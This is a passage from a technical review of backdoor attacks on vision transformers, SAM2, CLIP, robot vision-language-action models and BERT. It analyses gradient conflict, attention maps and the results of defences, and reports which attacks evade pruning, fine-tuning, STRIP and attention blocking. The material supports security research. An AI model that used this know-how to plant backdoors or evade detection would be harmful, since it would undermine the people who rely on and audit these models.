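The full attack nonetheless kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.32% after CleanerCLIP, a variant of CleanCLIP that had reduced BadCLIP's ASR to 1.61%. With a linear probe on ImageNet, its ASR was 87.43%. The paper's tables contradict its abstract, which gives an ASR above 99.90% under nineteen defences. Besides the CleanerCLIP result, the tables show an ASR of 97.05% under RoCLIP and 0.37% under SafeCLIP, both protective training methods, though SafeCLIP also left the model with a clean accuracy of only 15.21%.

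Liang and colleagues also tested printed triggers on real objects. The attack success rate (ASR) of BadCLIP++ fell from 99.99% to 65.03%. BadNets reached 17.86%, and BadCLIP, which was very effective on digital images, never succeeded.

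## Gradient measurements in a backdoored video segmentation model

Gradient dilution concerns how much weight triggered images carry in training. The direction of their gradients matters too, because a step that improves a model on clean images may strengthen or weaken a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this direction in SAM2. They found that standard backdoor attacks fail on SAM2, designed one that works (BadVSFM), and compared its gradients with those of the standard attacks to explain the difference.

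### Ordinary poisoning fails on SAM2

In SAM2, an image encoder turns each video frame into a grid of vectors, a separate prompt encoder converts the user's point, box or mask into vectors, and a mask decoder combines the two to mark the object. The attacker in this study wants the decoder to return an empty mask whenever the trigger is in view. They fine-tune a public model and release the result, so they have full control over training.

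Zhang and colleagues first used conventional single-stage training on SAM2, with triggers and empty masks on 5% of the data. They tried BadNets, Blended and WaNet triggers, as well as FIBA, which alters an image's spatial frequencies. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of frames with a completely empty mask. On DAVIS, a benchmark of 150 videos, the ASR was between 3.4% and 4.0% with point prompts and zero with box and mask prompts. On LVOS, which has 720 longer videos, it was zero for all prompt types. A clean model already returned empty masks for 2.1% of the DAVIS frames with point prompts, so the attacks had almost no effect.

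BadVSFM uses the same triggers but trains the model in two stages. The first stage changes only the image encoder. It uses the same two-term objective as the attacks on image encoders, but with squared distance instead of cosine similarity, and the target is the representation of an image the attacker chose. The second stage freezes the encoder and trains the mask decoder to return an empty mask for triggered frames under every type of prompt, while keeping its output on clean frames close to a reference decoder's.

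The table gives results on DAVIS for the BadNets trigger, including results for each stage alone. J&F is a standard score for segmentation on clean videos. It averages the overlap between the predicted and true masks and the accuracy of the predicted outline, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training | ASR, point (%) | ASR, box (%) | ASR, mask (%) | J&F, point | J&F, box | J&F, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
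| Clean data only | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.526 | 0.729 | 0.740 |
| Conventional BadNets | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.368 | 0.579 | 0.638 |
| Encoder stage only | 94.4 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 0.232 | 0.420 | 0.604 |
| Decoder stage only | 3.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.354 | 0.535 | 0.610 |
| Both stages (BadVSFM) | 93.0 | 92.2 | 48.3 | 0.377 | 0.586 | 0.643 |

The ASR is much lower with mask prompts because they give the model the true outline of the object in the first frame. *Vanish into Thin Air*, a 2025 paper on adversarial examples for SAM2, also identifies prompt guidance as an obstacle to attacks, along with the way SAM2 links consecutive frames. Part of SAM2's resistance to ordinary poisoning may therefore come from the prompt and have little to do with gradients.

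BadVSFM also works with the other triggers, though less consistently. With point prompts on DAVIS, the ASR was 95.3% for Blended, 85.5% for WaNet and 64.9% for FIBA. The Blended trigger in this study covers only a corner of the frame, which makes it a patch trigger. The two distributed triggers, WaNet and FIBA, had the lowest ASRs. All the main tests put the trigger in every frame, so they don't show whether the attack would work with only a few triggered frames in a longer video.

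Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on MedSAM2, BioSAM2, SAM2-Long and EdgeTAM. The ASR reached 93.2% on EdgeTAM and 92.3% on SAM2-Long with point prompts, and 88.6% on BioSAM2 even with mask prompts. But all four models are extensions or variants of SAM2, so these results provide little evidence about segmentation models with a different design.

### Measuring the angle

To find out why conventional training fails, Zhang and colleagues compared gradients on pairs of clean and triggered samples. For each pair, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image encoder's parameters on the clean sample (g_c) and on the triggered sample (g_t), then calculated cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. They did this for conventional BadNets and for BadVSFM, with the same trigger, in SAM2 on the DAVIS dataset.

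| Cosine between clean and triggered gradients | Conventional BadNets | BadVSFM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and median | 0.262 to 0.285 | −0.214 for both |
| Pairs with a negative cosine | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Pairs clearly on the dominant side | 66.2% above 0.2 | 51.9% below −0.2 |

The gradients mostly agree in the failed attack and mostly conflict in the successful one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that conventional training fits clean and triggered frames in largely similar ways, while BadVSFM separates their representations.

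The two cosines differ greatly, but the negative one indicates only a mild conflict. A cosine of −0.214 corresponds to an angle of 102 degrees, and one of 0.285 to 73 degrees, so both pairs of gradients are closer to perpendicular than to pointing in the same or opposite directions. Neither value is a chance result, because two random vectors with tens of millions of entries would almost always have a cosine within a thousandth of zero. The study lacks a control, such as the cosine between the gradients of two clean frames, or of a clean and a triggered frame in an unattacked model.

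### The effect on a training step

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the model takes a small step of size η against their sum. To a first approximation, the clean loss changes by

ΔL_clean ≈ −η · g_c · (g_c + g_t) = −η (1 + cos θ),

and the triggered loss changes by the same amount. At a cosine of −0.214, both losses fall by 0.786η. At 0.285 they fall by 1.285η. The conflict therefore slows learning by about a fifth compared with gradients at right angles, but the model still improves on both kinds of frame.

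The result depends on the gradients' lengths. If the triggered gradient is k times as long as the clean one, the clean loss changes by −η(1 + k cos θ), so it rises once k exceeds 1/0.214, or about 4.7. For k = 5, the clean loss rises by 0.07η, while the triggered loss falls by almost 24η. Zhang and colleagues report no gradient lengths, so we can't tell from their cosines alone whether steps on triggered frames damaged the clean task.

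The share of triggered data matters as well. If 5% of the data carries the trigger and the gradients are equally long, the average gradient is 0.95 g_c + 0.05 g_t. With a cosine of −0.214, a step along it changes the losses by

ΔL_clean ≈ −η (0.95 − 0.05 · 0.214) ≈ −0.94η, and

ΔL_triggered ≈ −η (0.05 − 0.95 · 0.214) ≈ +0.15η.

Performance on the clean task hardly drops, but the triggered loss rises. In ordinary poisoned training, even a mild conflict can therefore stop a backdoor from forming, unless the triggered gradient is more than about four times as long as the clean one. BadVSFM's encoder loss, at least as written, avoids this problem because it averages over triggered and clean frames separately and weights the two averages equally. The attack still had an ASR of 91.5% with point prompts when only 2% of the data carried the trigger. Equal weighting, rather than gradient angles, may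 explain part of BadVSFM's success. A simple test would be to use the same weighting in conventional BadNets training, which Zhang and colleagues did not try.

### An unstated loss

The same arithmetic makes the failure of the conventional BadNets attack puzzling. The attack's cosine is positive, so a step on a clean frame should also lower the loss on a triggered one. If that loss measures distance from an empty mask, as in BadNets training, the model should have been learning the backdoor even from clean frames.

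Zhang and colleagues do not state which loss they differentiated, at which point in training, or on how many pairs. A toy encoder with a single output, w · x, shows why the loss matters. Suppose it outputs 0.3 for both a clean image x and its triggered copy x′, and the loss is half the squared error. If the target output is 0 for both, the gradients with respect to w are 0.3x and 0.3x′, and their cosine is close to 1 because the two images are almost identical. If the target is 0 for x but 1 for x′, the gradients for the same encoder are 0.3x and −0.7x′, and their cosine is close to −1.

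The team may have used the true mask as the correct answer for both clean and triggered frames. We would then expect a positive cosine from a BadNets model that has not learned the trigger, since its errors on the two frames are nearly the same. The measurement would confirm that no backdoor had formed but would not explain why. Alternatively, the team may have used each attack's own training loss. BadVSFM's encoder loss requires similar frames to have different representations, so the loss itself creates conflict between the gradients, and the comparison with BadNets would reflect the difference in losses as much as the difference in trained encoders.

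The point in training matters for a related reason. When training reaches a minimum of the sum of two losses, their gradients cancel:

∇L_clean + ∇L_triggered = 0.

When the model has reached a compromise between its two goals, the gradients for those goals point in exactly opposite directions, unless both are zero. Gradients from single pairs of frames are noisier, but negative cosines late in training may simply mean that the model has reached such a compromise. If the team measured the finished model using the second-stage loss, the cosines would describe changes to an encoder that this stage leaves frozen.

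### Does the conflict cause the backdoor?

The best evidence for Zhang and colleagues' explanation comes from training each stage alone. With point prompts, the encoder stage gave an ASR of 94.4% and the decoder stage gave 3.9%. The decoder can't learn the attacker's output if triggered and clean frames have almost the same representation, and once the encoder separates them, the decoder hardly needs further training. The second stage mainly repairs clean performance, raising J&F from 0.232 to 0.377 with point prompts. It strengthens the attack only with mask prompts, raising the ASR from 39.5% to 48.3%.

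This establishes that the encoder has to change, but the experiment varied which part of the model was trained, not the angle between the gradients. An encoder could learn to separate the two kinds of frame while their gradients stayed at right angles. Gradients are vectors in parameter space, and opposite gradients do not by themselves mean that two representations are moving apart.

The empty mask is also an easy target, because an encoder that only garbles triggered frames could make the decoder find nothing, which counts as a success. When the attacker's goal was a circular mask in the middle of the frame, the average overlap with the circle was 42.0% with point prompts, 38.0% with boxes and 14.7% with masks. We can't compare these figures directly with the others, which are shares of frames, but they suggest much weaker control over the model's output.

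A test with compressed video raises a similar doubt. Heavy JPEG compression raised the ASR with mask prompts from 42.7% to 76.1%. Compression shouldn't make a trigger clearer, so the extra empty masks may come from the loss of image quality. The test did not include compressed frames without a trigger for comparison. Other changes weakened the attack, as expected. With point prompts, the ASR fell from 91.8% to 68.1% when three-quarters of the trigger was hidden, and to 76.4% when the trigger was halved in size.

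If the cosine between the clean and backdoor gradients is −0.214, a small step on clean data alone should raise the backdoor loss. The theory behind BadCLIP++ ties a backdoor's persistence to gradients that do not oppose each other, so BadVSFM's backdoor should fade when the model is fine-tuned on clean videos. But when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it for ten epochs on clean data equal to 10% of the original dataset, the ASR with point prompts rose from 93.0% to 97.8%. Either the cosines changed during fine-tuning, or they were computed from a loss that does not determine whether the attack succeeds. The steps may also have been too small to affect the backdoor, although fine-tuning changed clean performance considerably.

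The attention maps fit the view that the encoder learns to respond to the trigger, but they are only illustrations, with no numerical measure. Zhang and colleagues show three pairs of frames for BadVSFM, using attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. The maps peak at the patch in triggered frames and at objects and their edges in clean ones. For conventional BadNets, the maps for triggered and clean frames are almost identical. How far such maps can be trusted is a separate question.

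### Clean cost and defences

On DAVIS with point prompts, clean performance fell from a J&F of 0.526 for the clean model to 0.377 for BadVSFM, a loss of 28%. It fell by 20% with boxes and 13% with masks. The drop on LVOS was smaller, from 0.474 to 0.432 with point prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe clean performance as largely preserved, which is fair only in comparison with the failed attacks, the paper's main reference. Conventional BadNets scored 0.368 on DAVIS, so poisoning the data lowered J&F about as much whether or not a backdoor formed.

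A user who compared the released model with the original might well notice the difference. But the clean reference model may not show how well SAM2 can perform after good fine-tuning. Measured by overlap alone, it scored 0.642 with point prompts, while the backdoored model scored 0.784 after further fine-tuning on clean data. It is surprising that the backdoored model scored higher, and this makes it hard to estimate how much the attack reduces performance.

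Zhang and colleagues tested four defences in the first version of the paper, submitted on 26 December 2025, and added a fifth in a later version. None of the five removed the backdoor.

| Defence | ASR, point (%) | ASR, box (%) | ASR, mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 | 92.2 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10% clean data | 97.8 | 98.4 | 44.1 |
| Pruning, heaviest setting | 98.2 | 96.6 | 42.4 |
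| Spectral Signatures | 97.9 | 88.8 | 53.2 |
| STRIP | 97.9 | 92.2 | 53.0 |
| PGBD | 91.5 | 91.9 | 45.3 |

Pruning removes parts of the network, and PGBD is a recent method that alters internal activations. Spectral Signatures and STRIP are meant to pick out triggered samples, but the study reports only the ASR and clean scores after their use, not their true or false positive rates, so we can't tell how many triggered samples they caught. The PGBD result also needs checking, because its three scores with point prompts exactly match those for the lightest pruning.

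These methods were designed for classifiers, so adapting them to video segmentation required choices. Their failure shows that a defender can't simply reuse them, but a method designed for SAM2 might do better. BadVSFM's encoder loss pulls all triggered frames towards one representation, which should leave a fairly compact cluster that such a method could detect.

### The opposite pattern in robot models

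Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure of conventional backdoor attacks on these models to "gradient interference", in which the gradients of the normal task and the backdoor oppose each other. In BadVSFM, by contrast, gradient conflict accompanies a successful attack.

The experiments used OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Poisoning 5% of the data meant adding the trigger to between one and three recorded demonstrations per task. On a set of tasks that test spatial reasoning, BadNets made the robot carry out the attacker's action in only 0.8% of trials, an adapted version of the earlier BadVLA attack did so in 13.1%, and ATAAT did so in 83.5%. ATAAT adds a faint second pattern to the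 poisoned training images, meant to make the backdoor gradient perpendicular to the normal one. The attacker computes this pattern on a public encoder and needs no access to the robot model. A variant for attackers who control the fine-tuning stores the backdoor in neurons that normal tasks hardly use, and it reached 72.5%.

Chen and colleagues tracked the cosine between the gradients of the normal loss and the backdoor loss during training. It settled at around −0.4 for the adapted BadVLA attack and stayed near zero for ATAAT. This measurement is better specified than the one on SAM2 because they name both losses and show how the cosine changes over time.

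The explanation they draw from it, that the normal gradients overwhelm those of the backdoor, is less convincing. In that case the robot should still do its normal job, but the BadNets model completed only 4.5% of normal tasks and the BadVLA model 17.5%, against 91.5% for a model without a backdoor. With 5% of the data poisoned, a cosine of −0.4 and gradients of equal length, a step lowers the normal loss by 0.93η and raises the backdoor loss by 0.33η, which should produce a working robot without a backdoor. For the normal loss to rise, the backdoor gradient would have to be nearly 48 times as long as the normal one.

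In one of the paper's own experiments, on a set of longer tasks, Chen and colleagues left out the faint pattern and kept only the visible trigger, which makes the attack very similar to BadNets. The robot completed 88.1% of normal tasks, and the backdoor worked in 3.2% of trials. The tasks differ, but it is hard to see why much the same poisoning would ruin the baseline models and leave this one intact. The baSeline models' collapse probably has some further cause, perhaps in how the team adapted or trained them.

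The experiment shows that the faint pattern matters, because with it the attack succeeded in 84.7% of trials. But the pattern both brings the gradients to a right angle and makes the image's features resemble the attacker's target. Removing it removes both effects, so the experiment doesn't show that the angle is responsible. When the team computed the pattern on SigLIP instead of CLIP, the success rate was still 81.4%, but it fell to 22.7% with a vision transformer trained without text. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the similar feature spaces of models trained on images and text. The results fit an explanation based on features at least as well as one based on angles.

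The two studies' measurements are compatible because they concern different gradients. Zhang and colleagues measured those in SAM2's image encoder, while Chen and colleagues froze the image encoder and measured only those in adapters, small sets of trainable weights added elsewhere in the model. The failures also differed. Conventional BadNets left SAM2 working at reduced quality and unresponsive to the trigger, while the robot model stopped working. The studies would contradict each other if each claimed a general rule, one that conflict helps a backdoor and the other that it prevents one.

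A backdoor may form when the model has some feature that distinguishes triggered images from clean ones. BadVSFM trains the encoder to produce such a feature, and ATAAT's faint pattern may supply one that the frozen encoder already detects. This explanation is speculative, but it would account for the success of both attacks regardless of the cosine's sign.

Such a feature could also help a defender. Activation clustering, which divides a model's internal activations into two groups, reduced ATAAT's success rate from 83.5% to 27.1%. Its false positive rate is unclear because the paper's table lists 18.4% but the text seems to give 62.5%. Circuit Breakers, a defence that interrupts abnormal internal activations, reduced the success rate of the variant with the hidden neurons from 94.5% to 45.2% on one task.

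### Earlier work on controlling gradients

Conflicting gradients are a familiar problem in training one model for several tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a remedy called PCGrad. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other. For the clean gradient this gives

g_c′ = g_c − (g_c · g_t / ‖g_t‖²) g_t,

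which is at a right angle to g_t, so a small step along it no longer affects the triggered loss. At the angles in these studies the correction costs little. For unit gradients, the corrected step lowers the clean loss at a rate of 1 − cos² θ, which is 95% of the original rate at a cosine of −0.214 and 84% at −0.4.

Zhang and colleagues also cite *A Gradient Control Method for Backdoor Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which applied the idea to backdoors in language models when users train only a small set of weights. Like ATAAT, it treats conflict as an obstacle that the attacker should remove. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) does the same for a backdoor that the attacker can later erase. It compares the attack and erasure gradients with respect to the network that generates the trigger, not the model under attack. PCGrad, together with a fixed choice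 of samples, raised their cosine similarity to −0.35, which the paper describes as a substantial reduction in conflict.

| Work | Parameters | Gradients | Cosine, baseline | Cosine, proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | SAM2's image encoder | Clean and triggered frames, loss not stated | 0.262 to 0.285 | −0.214 |
| Chen and colleagues | Adapters in a robot model | Normal task and backdoor | About −0.4 | About 0 |
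| *Injection, Attack and Erasure* | Trigger generator | Attack and erasure | Below −0.35 | −0.35 |

A cosine of −0.35 is an improvement in one study, while a cosine of about −0.4 supposedly ruins the attack in another. These values are not directly comparable, because a cosine means little without the loss and parameters it refers to.

Applying PCGrad while training the encoder would also test directly whether BadVSFM depends on the conflict, because clean and triggered gradients would no longer oppose each other. If the backdoor still formed, the negative cosines would be a by-product of the attack. None of these papers reports such an experiment on an image encoder.

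Even a positive result would be of little direct use to someone who has downloaded a suspect model. Computing the cosine requires triggered images and, for the backdoor loss, the attacker's target. A defender who had both could run the model on the triggered images and look at the output.

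## What attention maps show when a trigger is present

Attention maps are not a reliable way to detect triggers, although they require only the model and an image, unlike gradient cosines. The maps in BadVSFM peaked at the trigger patch, and early studies of image classifiers found the same for other patch triggers. A defender could therefore look for images whose maps peak in an odd place, but later experiments show that a backdoor can work with almost no shift in attention, and that a patch can draw attention in a model without a backdoor.

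### Three kinds of map

The simplest map shows raw attention, the weights from a single layer. But by the last layer, each token has absorbed information from other patches. Suppose the token for a dog's ear took in information from the trigger in an earlier layer. A class token that attends to the ear then also receives information about the trigger, and the last layer's map doesn't show that transfer.

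Attention rollout follows the weights through all layers. Abnar and Zuidema introduced it for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix A. Because a layer adds its output to the token's existing vector, rollout gives half the weight to the token itself and half to attention:

Â = ½ (A + I),

where I is the identity matrix. It then multiplies the matrices of successive layers, so R = Â₂ Â₁ for a model with two layers. The map is the class token's row of R.

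This example uses a model with three tokens: the class token, a patch showing a dog and a patch with the trigger. The weights below are in that order.

| Layer and token | Attention weights | After adding I and halving |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, dog patch | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Layer 1, trigger patch | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Layer 2, class token | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |

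The class token's row of R is

0.6 · (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) + 0.3 · (0, 0.6, 0.4) + 0.1 · (0, 0, 1) = (0.48, 0.24, 0.28).

In the last layer's raw attention map, the dog patch has three times as much weight as the trigger. In the rollout map, the trigger has slightly more weight than the dog patch, because most of the dog patch's attention in the first layer went to the trigger.

Rollout is still an approximation because the equal split is a convention and the method leaves out the value vectors and the small networks that process each token separately. For example, a patch with an attention weight of 0.7 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes less (0.7 · 0.1 = 0.07) than one with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 (0.1 · 2 = 0.2).

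Gradient-based maps are computed for a particular output. Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional neural networks (CNNs) such as ResNet, uses the gradient of one class's score with respect to an intermediate layer to find the regions that support that class. GradRollout does something similar for transformers, multiplying the attention weights by the gradient of the class score. An encoder on its own doesn't produce a score, so the defender has to supply one, such as the similarity to a caption, and the map depends on that choice. Raw attention and rollout work on an encoder without a score.

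### Early evidence that patches draw attention

The claim that triggers attract attention rests largely on two studies of ImageNet classifiers, from 2022 and 2023, whose attacks are now outdated. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022), a version of which appeared at WACV in 2024, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues found that maps highlight patch triggers in transformers but not in CNNs. In their main attack, the trigger never appears during training. The poisoned images look like ordinary, correctly labelled images of the target class, but their features resemble those of a triggered image from another class.

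For each test image, the team made a map for the class the model predicted and placed a black square the size of the trigger over the map's highest point. The table gives averages over ten pairs of classes. Overlap is the area shared by the square and the trigger, divided by the total area they cover together. For example, two equal squares that share 64% of their area have an overlap of 0.47.

| Model | Overlap | ASR before blocking (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
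|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (CNN) | 0.19 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| ResNet-18 (CNN) | 0.07 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 55.4 |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 0.04 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 61.4 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 76.9 |
| PatchConv (transformer) | 0.27 | 38.4 | 14.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| CaiT (transformer) | 0.66 | 83.9 | 31.0 | 85.3 | 74.2 |

Blocking the highlighted region also restored many correct answers. ViT-Base recognised 66% of the triggered images after blocking, up from 21.4%, so the region did affect the output. The comparison between architectures is weaker because the team used Grad-CAM and related methods on the CNNs but GradRollout on the transformers. Three methods failed on ResNet-18, but the team did not try them on a transformer.

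Subramanya and colleagues trained only the final linear layer and froze everything below it, which is a more serious limitation for foundation models. The attention weights for a triggered image were therefore the same as in the clean model, and raw attention or rollout would have given the same map before and after the attack. The backdoor could affect the map only through the gradient of the class score. The experiment shows how a poisoned classifier uses a clean encoder, but provides little evidence about attention in a poisoned encoder.

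Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (*You Are Catching My Attention*, CVPR 2023) fine-tuned pretrained models on poisoned data and compared white-square triggers with a faint picture blended over the whole image. One square exactly covered a patch of the transformer's grid, while another of the same size straddled four. DeiT-T and DeiT-S are small vision transformers, and the figures are attack success rates in per cent.

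| Trigger | DeiT-T | DeiT-S | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square covering one patch | 96.29 | 96.30 | 91.53 | 94.08 |
| Square straddling four patches | 91.07 | 94.04 | 92.43 | 94.58 |
| Blended, fainter | 21.21 | 21.64 | 94.83 | 94.73 |
| Blended, stronger | 91.48 | 94.81 | 99.22 | 99.89 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that transformers are more sensitive to patch triggers than to blended ones, but the difference is large only for the fainter blend. The stronger blend had an attack success rate within five percentage points of the aligned square's.

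The attention maps, averaged over all layers of DeiT-T, peaked clearly at the aligned square but hardly changed for the straddling square or the blended picture. The straddling square and the stronger blend still worked more than 91% of the time, so in this early study a backdoor could work without a visible shift in attention.

The team then designed BadViT, whose trigger is optimised to draw as much attention as possible. It reached an ASR of 100% on all six transformers tested. On clean versions of these models, the same trigger produced the target class in at most 0.02% of cases. A patch that captures attention therefore produces the target class only after poisoned training links the two. Capturing attention does seem to make that link easier to learn. With 1% of the data poisoned, BadViT still had an ASR of 100%, while a plain white square had an ASR of 0.02%.

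### Backdoors with almost normal maps

Attention to a trigger can help an attacker but also reveal the trigger, so a natural next step is to put the trigger where the model's attention is already concentrated. Wang, Wang and Jing did this with a faint trigger in *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (AAAI 2025). They compared the attention maps of each image with and without the trigger and added up the absolute differences over all patches. If the weights in a map add up to 1, a total difference of 0.4 means that a fifth of the attention has moved. Two other attacks, TrojViT and DBIA, are designed to attract attention. All the results are for DeiT-Base on ImageNet.

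| Attack | Change in attention | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0.011 | 93.84 |
| Attention-imperceptible attack | 0.078 | 99.97 |
| BadNets | 0.091 | 96.03 |
| TrojViT | 0.399 | 98.98 |
| BadViT, fainter variant | 0.417 | 99.76 |
| DBIA | 0.503 | 97.38 |

BadNets and WaNet were not designed to hide from attention maps, but they changed attention far less than the three attacks designed to change it. Large shifts therefore seem typical of attacks that aim for them, not of backdoors in general. Wang and colleagues object that anomalies remain in the BadNets and WaNet maps, but the evidence they give is example images. The ranking also depends on the measure. On a second measure, based on squared differences, WaNet changed the maps more than BadNets did.

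Blocking did little against the new attack. Its ASR was 99.93% with the most attended patch covered. With 16 patches covered, it was still 85.18%, and clean accuracy had fallen from 81.54% to 77.53%. But the trigger occupied more patches than the team ever covered, so the defence may have failed because the trigger was spread out rather than because the attention map was inconspicuous. Testing the defence on a version confined to four patches, which had an ASR of 99.76% without any defence, would have helped to separate the two explanations. The team also tried PatchDrop, which removes random patches and counts how often the predicted label changes. It flagged at most 3.8% of triggered images and about 10% of clean ones, which is worse than guessing.

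*PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a faint trigger that preserves the attention map and can be placed anywhere in the image. The ASR averaged 99.13% over all positions and four datasets. The team also tested Subramanya and colleagues' blocking defence against PASTA and several older attacks. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR across the four datasets.

| Attack | ASR after blocking (%) |
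|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.58 to 33.62 |
| WaNet | 1.56 to 88.75 |
| BadViT | 52.00 to 99.31 |
| TrojViT | 94.80 to 99.58 |
| DBIA | 100 on all four |
| PASTA, trigger in one fixed place | 55.59 to 96.52 |
| PASTA, trigger in ten fixed places | 99.99 to 100 |

Liu and colleagues attribute PASTA's resistance partly to its normal attention maps and partly to the number of places the trigger can occupy. The number of places fits the results well, since a single black square can't cover ten patches. The attention explanation fits poorly, because if conspicuous attention made a trigger easy to block, the defence should have worked best against BadViT, TrojViT and DBIA, which are designed to draw attention. Instead, it worked best against BadNets. The square may have been too small for DBIA's trigger, which covers several patches, but this doesn't explain the result for BadViT.

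WaNet's trigger warps the whole image, so covering one spot should leave most of the trigger intact. The ASR after blocking was 78% or more on the two ImageNet datasets, but only 14.50% on CIFAR-10 and 1.56% on CIFAR-100. Blocking must sometimes disrupt a backdoor for reasons unrelated to finding the trigger, so a fall in ASR does not prove that the attention map highlighted the right place.

In the rollout maps that Liu and colleagues show, PASTA produces no noticeable shift, and they acknowledge that it is still unclear how the model picks up the trigger. Their measurements of the overall distance between the maps also vary with the dataset. BadViT changed attention about as much as BadNets on a subset of ImageNet (3.74 against 3.25), but over three times as much on the full dataset (8.89 against 2.69).

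Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion*, spread subtle changes over the parts of the image where the attention gradient is high. The attack success rate was between 95.13% and 99.85% for three transformers on three datasets. They argue that a defender can defeat a local trigger by discarding the patches that receive most attention, and that a trigger spread over the image avoids this. The argument is plausible, but they tested no attention-based defence and show no attention maps. The evidence for using attention gradients to place the changes is also mixed, because random placement gave a higher success rate in two of the three versions they compared.

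### Attention concentration in language models

Studies of language models have gone further in measuring attention across whole collections of models. Lyu's doctoral thesis, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025), compares clean and backdoored versions of BERT, a text encoder, trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. Lyu calls an attention head focused if more than a set share of tokens give their largest attention weight to the same token, and says the head drifts if inserting the trigger moves that focus to the trigger.

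On film reviews, 79% of backdoored models had at least one drifting head that normally focused on a sentiment word such as "brilliant", compared with 10% of clean models. The contrast was greater for heads that normally focus on punctuation or on the marker tokens at the start and end of a text, which drifted in 80 to 93% of backdoored models across four sets of reviews and in at most 1% of clean ones. These rates are much stronger evidence than a few example maps, but the experimenter had to know the trigger to make the comparison.

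Lyu also removed the drifting heads. Accuracy on triggered texts rose by 22 to 32 percentage points, so the heads contributed to the attack. But attacks of this kind usually succeed over 95% of the time, so most triggered texts would still have been misclassified. Removing the heads that had focused on sentiment words raised accuracy by less than three points, compared with 15 to 22 points for those that had focused on punctuation and marker tokens. The procedure also blocked information that normally bypasses attention through the residual stream, so the drift may not account for the whole improvement.

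Another experiment in the thesis added a training loss that pushes attention towards the trigger. This loss made attacks more successful at almost all poisoning rates, much as BadViT's trigger did for images. But the heads' average attention to punctuation and marker tokens looked similar in clean and backdoored models, so a defender who measures only that average can miss the attention concentrated on the trigger.

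*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that triggers produce very consistent patterns in certain heads of language models, across models and settings. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) examined vision-language models with a trigger in the text prompt. Over 375 clean and 375 triggered samples, a clean model attended most to the start-of-prompt token, while a backdoored model shifted its attention to the trigger. The shift appeared during training at about the same time as triggered inputs began to have similar features. The paper reports a strong correlation between the two but doesn't establish that one causes the other.

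For images, the closest equivalent to a trigger word is a square that covers one patch of the grid. A blended picture or a warp changes many or all of the tokens slightly, so attention has no single token to concentrate on. We can therefore infer little about distributed triggers from these results. The need for a baseline does carry over to images. Clean language models also concentrate their attention, often on a token with almost no meaning, so a peak is informative only if we know where the same heads attend without a trigger.

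### What a map can prove

Clean vision transformers also have attention peaks. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that in several large models, including DINOv2, a few tokens have unusually large norms and draw a lot of attention, often in plain background such as sky. These tokens hold less information about their own patch and more about the whole image, which suggests that the model reuses them to store global information. A defender might mistake one of these peaks for a trigger. Comparing the attention maps of an image with and without the trigger would cancel most of them, but only an experimenter has both versions of the image.

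There is also an older dispute about whether attention explains a model's output at all. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that it often doesn't. In text classifiers with pre-transformer architectures, they found that attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. If two patches have the same value vector, for instance, moving weight between them changes the attention map but not the layer's output.

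Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative attention weights separately for each input, without showing that a trained model would produce them. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. These arguments support treating an attention peak at the trigger as a reasonable clue to what the model is using, but a normal map doesn't show that an image is free of triggers, since attacks such as PASTA succeed with almost normal maps.

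The choice of images can make attention maps look like stronger evidence than they are. Subramanya and colleagues state that they did not cherry-pick their examples, but the attack had succeeded in every one. On ViT-Base, the attack failed on 38.6% of the triggered images, and maps of those images would be a useful control. If those maps highlighted the trigger just as clearly, the highlighting could not explain why the attack worked on the other images. Plotting software can also mislead readers because it often rescales each map to its own maximum, which makes a weak peak in one image look as bright as a strong peak in another.

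Stronger evidence comes from changing the attention and observing the output. Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AtPatch*, did this in a vision transformer with a BadNets backdoor, trained on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST). They took 100 images on which the attack succeeded and set all attention to the trigger's tokens to zero. The attack then worked on only three of the images. When they did the same to the other tokens one at a time, it still worked on an average of 99.3 images.

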